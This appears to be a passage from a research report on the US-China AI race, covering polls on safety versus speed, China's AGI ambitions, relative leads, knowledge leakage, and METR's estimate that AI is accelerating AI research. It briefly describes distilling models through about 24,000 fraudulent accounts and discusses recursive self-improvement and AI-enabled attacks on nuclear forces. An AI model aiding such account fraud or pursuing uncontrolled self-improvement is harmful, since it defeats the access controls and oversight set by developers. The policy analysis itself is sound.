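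A direct test for AI would give two groups the same facts about American and Chinese AI and describe the situation as a race to only one of them. Experiments like this are scarce. The closest American one is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They told all their participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. Some participants read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles:

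- The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official.
- The second warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

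On average, people weakly agreed with both building more military AI and cooperating. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so whether someone wanted more military AI barely predicted whether they wanted to cooperate. Each question stated a drawback of the policy, but many people still didn't treat the two as alternatives.

The articles mostly made little difference. The one urging America to stay ahead did not noticeably increase support for military AI. The article quoting Musk, which warned against the race, reduced that support by 27 percent and made readers more likely to see military investment and cooperation as an either-or choice. The Hawking article gave the same warning but had no clear effect. With three articles and two policies to compare, the Musk result could be partly luck.

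The experiment can't show the effect of the arms race idea by itself, because every participant had already read that an arms race was beginning. It also predates ChatGPT, and Americans have heard far more about AI and China since then.

An experiment in China, reported in *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, came closer to testing the effect of the rivalry itself. Internet users who were reminded of US-China competition in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, became more willing to share their personal data with private companies. The increase was concentrated among men and people with a college education, and the researchers think nationalism probably explains it. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which the same nationalist feeling makes people reject foreign AI and support their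 own country's. Reminders of rivalry can evidently change what some people are willing to do, but being willing to share data is very different from wanting fewer safety rules.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the debate about extinction say that the more people hear about AI destroying humanity, the less they care about harms it already causes, such as reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this zero-sum claim the distraction hypothesis. They tested it thoroughly in experiments, published in PNAS as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*.

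They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about different risks. If the distraction hypothesis were right, headlines about catastrophe would raise concern about extreme risks and lower concern about present harms.

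In the experiments, headlines about AI's existential risks made people more concerned about those risks but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments had so many participants that they would probably have detected a large drop in concern about immediate harms. But reading a few headlines takes only a minute or two, so the experiments cannot rule out a slower effect from months of news coverage.

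The result is about concern, and someone can be very worried about biased hiring software and extinction at the same time. Legislators' time and research funding are more limited. If a committee holds ten hearings on AI in a year and devotes four to extreme risks, only six are left for everything else. A foundation with a fixed budget has the same problem. But alarm about extinction might lead to more hearings and bring in new donors, and then work on present harms would not have to shrink. To find out, researchers would have to track hearings, bills and grants as talk of extinction grew, and estimate what would have happened without it.

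Some policies serve both causes, which eases the competition for legislators' time. Writing in TIME in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Daniel Privitera, who runs an AI research centre, rejected the choice between present and future risks. They proposed, among other things, that governments require outside experts to test new models for dangerous capabilities as well as for bias, privacy violations and made-up answers. A single law could require all of these tests, but legislators would still have to decide how much of the testing budget to spend on each.

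### Polls that build in the choice

Many polls ask Americans to choose between safety and speed. In one that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules for AI even if that slowed progress. Only 9 percent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. The think tank's main concern is American competitiveness, so the result is more convincing than it would be from a group campaigning for regulation.

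But the question assumes that the rules slow AI down. Respondents who think good rules would help AI spread by building trust have no way to say so, and will presumably choose the rules. The 80 percent includes both people who would accept slower progress for more safety and people who don't think more safety requires slower progress.

A Fox News poll of voters offered two options, each combining a pace of AI development with a reason for it. About 8 in 10 chose careful development to manage risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither option suits someone who wants to move fast to cure diseases, or someone who thinks careful development is the way to stay ahead of China.

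Far fewer people favour speed when a poll offers a middle option. In another Fox News poll, described in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, only 6 percent of voters said the use of AI was moving too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did.

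| Poll | Options | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly; develop AI quickly even if it means fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Fox News, two options | Careful development to manage risks; rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Fox News, three options | AI use is moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly | About 60% too quickly, 30% right pace, 6% too slowly |
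| Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly; not sure | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |

These polls asked about different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, it looks as if many people who choose speed when they have only two options are content with the present pace and don't want to go faster.

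The preference for caution holds under more than one wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that a majority favoured binding oversight under every framing tested. The institute campaigns for such oversight, but its result agrees with Gallup's. The forced choices can't measure how much speed people would give up for a given gain in safety.

Either-or framings can also hide that people want both things. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing America's lead to China. But in the firm's survey a year earlier, a majority had also supported keeping that lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities and choose safety when they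 have to pick. Similarly, people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey did not treat competing and cooperating with China as opposites.

The results of polls about American leadership in AI also depend on their answer scales. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" on whether the public sees AI as a contest that America must win. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for America to lead. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 percent, close to RAND's figure. Similar opinions can therefore be reported as a large majority or a minority. RAND also says that the public seems to want winning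 the race to be "a top national priority", but rating one goal on a scale doesn't show how people would rank it against others.

In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while only 12 percent thought the United States was. Yet most Americans say that AI is moving too quickly, which suggests that believing their country is behind does not make people demand speed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both countries in the supposed race.

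### Overestimating how far opponents disagree

False polarization is the tendency to think that opponents disagree more than they do. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) found it among people on opposite sides of the American abortion debate. Bengio and Privitera warn in TIME that people arguing about AI are prone to the same error. If I wrongly believe that you don't care about safety, I may harden my rhetoric. You may then conclude that I don't care about progress, and we can end up disagreeing more than we did at first.

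The actual gap between American Democrats and Republicans on the pace of AI is small. YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Gallup found a nine-point gap on safety rules, with 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans in favour of keeping them.

To find out whether people think the gap is larger than it is, researchers would also have to ask each side to guess the other's answers. If Democrats guessed, say, that only 40 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, they would be imagining a gap of 31 points when the real gap is 5. These polls didn't ask people to guess, so Bengio and Privitera's warning is plausible for AI but hasn't yet been tested.

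The parties differ more about leadership. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for America to lead in AI. Agreement between voters also does not mean that politicians and companies agree. A senator and a chief executive may both say they want safe AI and rapid progress, but disagree about who should be able to delay a model's release.

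## Are the United States and China racing towards the same goal?

Mostly they are not. The Chinese government's published plans are about using AI throughout the economy, while the leading American companies are trying to build AGI and racing mainly against one another. However, several Chinese companies say they want AGI too, and in late 2026 people in China began to discuss it more openly.

Two countries are in a race only if they are pursuing the same goal. If the Chinese state were racing to AGI, it would probably name AGI as a goal, concentrate scarce computing power in one or a few projects, spend on frontier models at roughly the American rate, and keep its methods secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, combined central control, vast spending and secrecy.

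### What China's plans aim for

China's main blueprint for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which Premier Li Qiang introduced in 2024 and the State Council detailed in August 2025. As Transformer points out, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its targets are for how widely the country's firms and institutions use AI. China wants the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition*. China could meet those targets with models far short of AGI.

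VandeHei (2026), in the Axios article *Inside China's mind on AI*, counts 52 mentions of AI in China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, about five times as many as half a decade earlier, and notes that computing power now has its own chapter. But on AGI, the plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that may be a weaker commitment than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

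Other official writing takes a similar view. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed the world over decades as millions of people found uses for them, and no country won them on a particular day. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

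China has domestic reasons to think this way. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, which helps explain its interest in robots, and it wants to depend less on cheap exports. Many of the government's advisers also doubt that AGI is close. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, reports that most influential policy advisers saw today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. If the government shares this view, it has little reason to concentrate all its resources on reaching AGI first.

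### Computing power, money and secrecy

The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, according to Transformer. Much of the building is local. The city of Beijing, for example, planned to add 50,000 petaflops of computing power for AI in the second half of 2026 (Deng, 2026, *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI*). A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, roughly what one Nvidia H200 chip can do in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. If the city's figure also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, its target is equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. American companies are already putting hundreds of thousands of AI chips into their data centres.

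A state that wanted AGI above all else would probably take chips from weaker companies and give them to the strongest. China has instead left many developers to compete for customers, which *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls "brutal domestic AI competition".

American technology companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Congress figures for both countries in April 2026, published in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

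These figures aren't directly comparable, because Alibaba is only one company and American data centres serve customers as well as train new models. But Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, so even ten Chinese companies spending at that rate would invest less than a third as much as the four American ones. There is a similar gap between developers that specialise in AI models. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised around $2 billion from investors, including in its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

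There is also little sign of secrecy. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Secrecy is currently more common among American companies than Chinese ones. Many Chinese companies release detailed technical reports and open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Most of the best American models are closed, and Chan says American companies have pulled back from sharing their latest research. Companies have commercial reasons for both choices, because open models attract users and closed ones are easier to charge for.

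### Is the real race between American companies?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known argument against the race story in his book chapter "The most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

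The chapter also identifies the assumptions behind the story. Two of them, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, are that AI can speed up AI research and that, past a certain point, the leader could keep or extend its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI might plausibly reach such a point. He therefore rejects the claim that China is racing without dismissing the idea that superintelligence would matter. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true if American leaders act on it, since China may then feel it has to race.

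In The Wire China, he and Loke say that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. The spending figures support the first part of this, as does the account of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best.

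Coxon is only one employee, but his account fits the state of the competition. If Chinese models are months behind, another American company is most likely to beat OpenAI or Anthropic to the next advance.

This affects which policies make sense. American law could slow all American developers at once, without Beijing's agreement. It might also give each of them some reassurance that holding back would not let a domestic competitor take the lead. Restricting chip sales to China, by contrast, does not slow the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. The time the United States could spend on caution depends on the size of its lead over China and how long that lead would last.

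Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. The Wire China article was also published in 2025, before some of the best evidence that those companies take AGI seriously came out.

### The evidence that China is racing

The absence of a Chinese state programme doesn't settle whether the two countries are racing towards the same goal, because private companies lead the American race too. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. Applying the same standard to both countries means looking at what Chinese companies are doing.

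The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, now considers AGI the company's main objective. In the autumn of 2025, he gave a keynote speech in Hangzhou titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". The speech helped drive Alibaba's share price to historic levels, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Such statements should be read with some caution, since Chinese chief executives, like American ones, can talk about superintelligence to impress investors.

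Chinese models are also very good. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and in early December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026, "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?"). In November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, and that the company said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. These models show that Chinese companies can compete near the frontier. They are weaker evidence of what the companies want, because a model that is good at programming is just as useful to a firm that only wants to sell programming tools.

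Some of what looks like adoption may also be research towards AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that training ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, China's spending on robots could bring it closer to AGI, and an observer who counted only spending on language models would miss that.

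Chan says China has a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips and the machines that produce them, though Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, reported no signs of a major investment in such a project for AGI. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign export controls. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, which the Dutch company ASML cannot sell to China, but commercial use is probably years away.

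China would need more chips whether it wanted AGI or only wider use of AI, so we can't tell from its chip programme which it wants. But the programme could remove the main obstacle to racing later. The Council on Foreign Relations says China is pursuing a somewhat different strategy from America's "by choice or by necessity". More chips might change little if the strategy is a choice. But if it is a necessity, China's leaders could start spending heavily on frontier models once they had enough chips, and their present restraint is poor evidence of what they would do then.

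VandeHei thinks the US and Chinese governments have the same goal. He writes that both believe the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and come out ahead economically and militarily, but that they differ over how to get there. On this reading, China's interest in adoption is a strategy for winning, and it could change if another strategy looked better.

### What published plans can hide

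Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. Most military uses, such as steering drones or finding weaknesses in software, do not require AGI, so armed forces can compete hard over AI without aiming for AGI. But military work is what a government is least likely to describe in a public plan, so the absence of an AGI project from the AI+ Initiative does not show that China has no secret one.

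Chinese plans are still informative. Ministries, local governments and banks use them to decide what to support, so a plan that misstated the country's priorities would also misdirect its own officials. A very large project would also be difficult to hide. It would need many of the country's best engineers and huge numbers of chips, which Chinese companies are short of, and those companies would notice if both started to disappear. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against a national effort on the American scale, but much weaker evidence against a small project that prepares for a larger one.

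### Signs of change in late 2026

In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could rapidly improve itself in an "intelligence explosion", develop goals at odds with human expectations, and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

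The warning came two months after VandeHei had written that China's leaders worry about AI turning against the regime, not about AI ending humanity. He had some evidence for this, since China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, had warned that September about AI's use in "cognitive warfare" and the danger to the country's political security. The later warning makes VandeHei's generalisation harder to defend, though one journal article doesn't prove that the leadership has changed its mind.

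Chinese developers have also begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". The LessWrong post reports an impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

A Chinese official who came to expect an intelligence explosion would have more reason to want China to get there first, but also more reason to fear that nobody could control the result, so it isn't obvious which way this expectation would push policy. A change in where the government sends chips and money would be a sign that it had joined a race. Diplomatic language is a poor guide. For example, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that when Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September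 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to this, which doesn't commit China to anything.

### Who is ahead?

According to VandeHei, most experts he talks to thought in September 2026 that the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones. He adds that there is no reliable way to measure the gap and that every new model changes the estimates. In April, Chan had put the gap at "several months or more".

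A half-year gap and the 2.7 percent lead in the 2026 Stanford AI Index can both be right. If the best score on a test rises by 6 percent a year, a model that is half a year behind will score about 3 percent lower. If AI starts to improve faster, the same half-year gap will mean a larger difference in what the models can do. The gap also varies by task. In an older comparison reported by CFR, an American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 20 percent at software engineering and by far more on some tests of cybersecurity.

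For other parts of the contest, the answer is different.

| What is compared | Who is ahead | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | Lead of about half a year in September 2026 | VandeHei |
| AI chips | United States | Nvidia's best chips far outperform Huawei's | Chan |
| New electricity supply | China | Likely to add almost six times as much generating capacity in the next five years | VandeHei |
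| Industrial robots | China | Installed more than half of the world's new ones in 2024 | VandeHei |
| Use of cheap models by developers | China | Made five of the six most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter | VandeHei |
| Income from AI models | United States | American developers earn far more from their models | Chan |

Which advantages matter most depends on the goal. Chan says that if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered, the United States would have the decisive advantage. For a country that wants AI in every factory, cheap models, electricity and robots may matter more.

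The factors in the table also affect one another. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them into large systems, which use more power than American systems for the same work. This is less of a problem for China because it has so much electricity. In 2025 it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, and in the past four years it has added as much as the entire American grid has. About 80 percent of the 2025 capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum, so the 540-gigawatt figure overstates how much electricity China gained. Plentiful electricity can't fully make up for China's shortage of chips, and the United States, which leads in chips, can't use all the chips it could buy if its data centres have to wait for power.

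Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents, and China ahead in physical AI. The two countries also have different strengths within robotics. China's Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers can draw on the country's suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric cars. But Chan credits American developers, including Google DeepMind, with some of the best models for controlling robots. On self-driving cars, VandeHei says that China is far ahead, while Chan describes America's Waymo and Tesla as the industry's leaders.

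China's policy aims mainly at adoption, but even its lead there is uncertain. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries produce contradictory results, depending on whom they ask and what they count. OpenRouter's rankings instead measure popularity among developers, who can easily switch to whichever model is cheapest, so the rankings probably favour Chinese models more than a count of all AI users would.

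Some successes are also hard to credit to one country. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because the model is fast and inexpensive. That counts as adoption of a Chinese model, but it also makes an American company more productive. *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the race story hides such connections, since supply chains, researchers and open-source projects still link the two countries.

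## Which parts of the US-China contest are zero-sum?

Relative military power is zero-sum, and so is the division of anything in fixed supply, such as this year's output of advanced chips. Scientific and medical advances are mostly not zero-sum, and both countries lose if AI causes a disaster that crosses borders. But if a lead in AI could let one country defeat the other, each would have reason to treat almost any gain by its rival as a danger.

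### The case for a decisive lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will dominate everyone else. He imagines billions of automated scientists working day and night, and military technology advancing as far in under a decade as it did in the whole 20th century. His example of such a gap is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years behind the American-led coalition in technology. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

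He also wants a lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it can control its AI, while a country two months ahead would be too afraid of its rival to stop.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compared a nation without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he thinks it is more important that the most powerful countries are democracies. According to the news site The Decoder, the central demand of his January 2026 essay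 *The Adolescence of Technology* is that democracies themselves avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

The full argument for a decisive lead has six steps, and each depends on a further condition.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | AI can do the work that now takes researchers most of their time |
| A small lead grows | Progress keeps accelerating despite limits on chips, electricity and experiments |
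| The rival cannot catch up | The leader keeps its methods and models secret |
| Better AI produces better weapons | Factories and armed forces can keep up with the new designs |
| The weapons are decisive | They can disarm a nuclear power before it retaliates |
| The advantage lasts | The leader uses it to stop the rival from recovering |

If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have a 26 percent chance of being right. A defence minister could reasonably be alarmed by those odds, even though the argument would probably be wrong.

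The size of the lead also matters. America is about half a year ahead. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, that lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, far less than the coalition's advantage in 1991. For it to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times as fast as usual. Amodei's comparison, taken literally, requires an even greater speed-up, since centuries separate medieval swordsmen from the Marines.

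Aschenbrenner gives another reason why a short lead might be enough. If AI improves itself very quickly, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond that level. He suggests that the side with the better AI could use it to hack and shut down a rival's armed forces before building many new weapons.

### How quickly can a rival copy the leader?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject this view. They point out that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. They argue that a lead will be temporary unless the leader uses it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten the rival into permanent submission.

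Their main reason is knowledge leakage, the spread of AI methods and capabilities to rivals through publication, copying, hiring or theft. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

Even when a lab keeps a method secret, its rivals can learn from seeing that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own.

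Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces jokes from OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

These cases show that followers can stay close to the leader, but they don't show that followers can catch up. OpenAI had o1 working before releasing it, so DeepSeek was more than four months behind. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, and copying a model's outputs is a poor way to overtake it. After years of leakage, the best Chinese models are still months behind. For someone who believes AI will soon improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months at the right time could be decisive.

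Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. Leaders in these fields rely on vast investment, specialised factories and knowledge that people learn on the job and can't easily write down. AI methods spread more easily, through papers, online access to models and researchers who change jobs.

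Aschenbrenner agrees that AI methods are easy to take. He thinks someone could explain the key ones in a one-hour call, and that Chinese developers already have the practical skill to use them. But he sees this as a security failure that America can fix by locking down its AI companies. Arbel and Tokson are more doubtful. They say the companies' defences are often too weak to stop skilled government hackers, especially when the companies are in a hurry. If leaks are unavoidable, America speeds China up by speeding up itself, but a lead is worth more if better security can stop most of them. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because companies may not notice a successful theft.

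Arbel and Tokson think a lead is even less durable in business. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which helps the biggest one keep its lead. AI models have few of these network effects, and users can switch to whichever is cheaper, faster or more reliable. They acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies will find other ways to keep customers. For example, an AI agent that has spent a year learning how a firm works could be hard to replace.

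### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could, in principle, give its owner a lasting lead. They doubt that it will, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and each further gain in AI has required a much larger increase in computing power. They expect hardware and electricity to become the main limits, and China is good at building power stations. They also argue that a rival would catch up once its own AI began to improve itself.

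New evidence on this came out six months after their article. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

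The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

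Even so, the finding weakens Arbel and Tokson's appeal to diminishing returns. METR saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the help from AI must also be larger than the overall figure suggests. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Models improve through better methods and more computing power, and only progress in methods has sped up. If each used to contribute half of the progress, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their own work has to speed up even more, by four to nine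 times in Cotra's rough estimate. This rises to perhaps ten times once she allows for good ideas becoming harder to find.

Yet doubling the pace once is different from accelerating again and again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks self-improvement into a loop:

1. Better AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power.
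3. More research effort produces better AI.

Davidson thinks METR's evidence strengthens the first link a great deal and the others less. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later. He concludes that the evidence for continued acceleration is real but not overwhelming, and that it "could go either way".

If progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects fully automated AI research to make it two to three times as fast. A half-year lead would then be worth 12 to 18 months of progress at the old rate, which is valuable but far smaller than the coalition's advantage over Iraq. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on the loop continuing to accelerate. METR's finding makes that more plausible but doesn't establish it.

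METR did not study Chinese developers, so its report can't show how soon they would get the same speed-up. Catching up may be harder than Arbel and Tokson expect. Anthropic's staff already use internal models in their research, and rivals can't distil a model they have no access to. A shortage of computing power would also hurt China more at present, because America has better chips.

### Could the leader defeat a nuclear power?

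Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, which makes them hard to hack. An attacker would also need near-perfect success. A country with 600 warheads that lost 99 percent of them would still have six, enough to destroy several cities.

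Nobody can test these claims yet, because the technology doesn't exist. But leaders may act on them anyway, and a country that expects its rival to become invincible has a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars out of this kind of fear. They find it hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they are less sure what either would do if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous", at least initially. So even on his account, both countries would be in danger as one approached a decisive lead.

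It is also unclear what the winner would do next. In *Winning Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern complains that enthusiasts for arms races don't explain how they would make a lead last. Gwern's example is John von Neumann, who favoured a nuclear attack on Moscow. This could in theory have preserved America's nuclear supremacy, but America was never going to do it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

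Aschenbrenner proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join the democracies' coalition. Both treat who leads as zero-sum, but hope to end with an agreement that benefits the loser too. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, considers the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

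### When does a rival's gain become a threat?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its partner would benefit more, because the partner could later become an enemy. He expressed a deal's value to a state as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much the state cares about the difference.

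Suppose a deal would give country A 2 units of wealth and country B 4. The deal is worth 2 − 2*k* to A, where *k* is A's sensitivity to the gap between their gains. If *k* is greater than 1, A refuses. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between long-standing adversaries and in matters of security.

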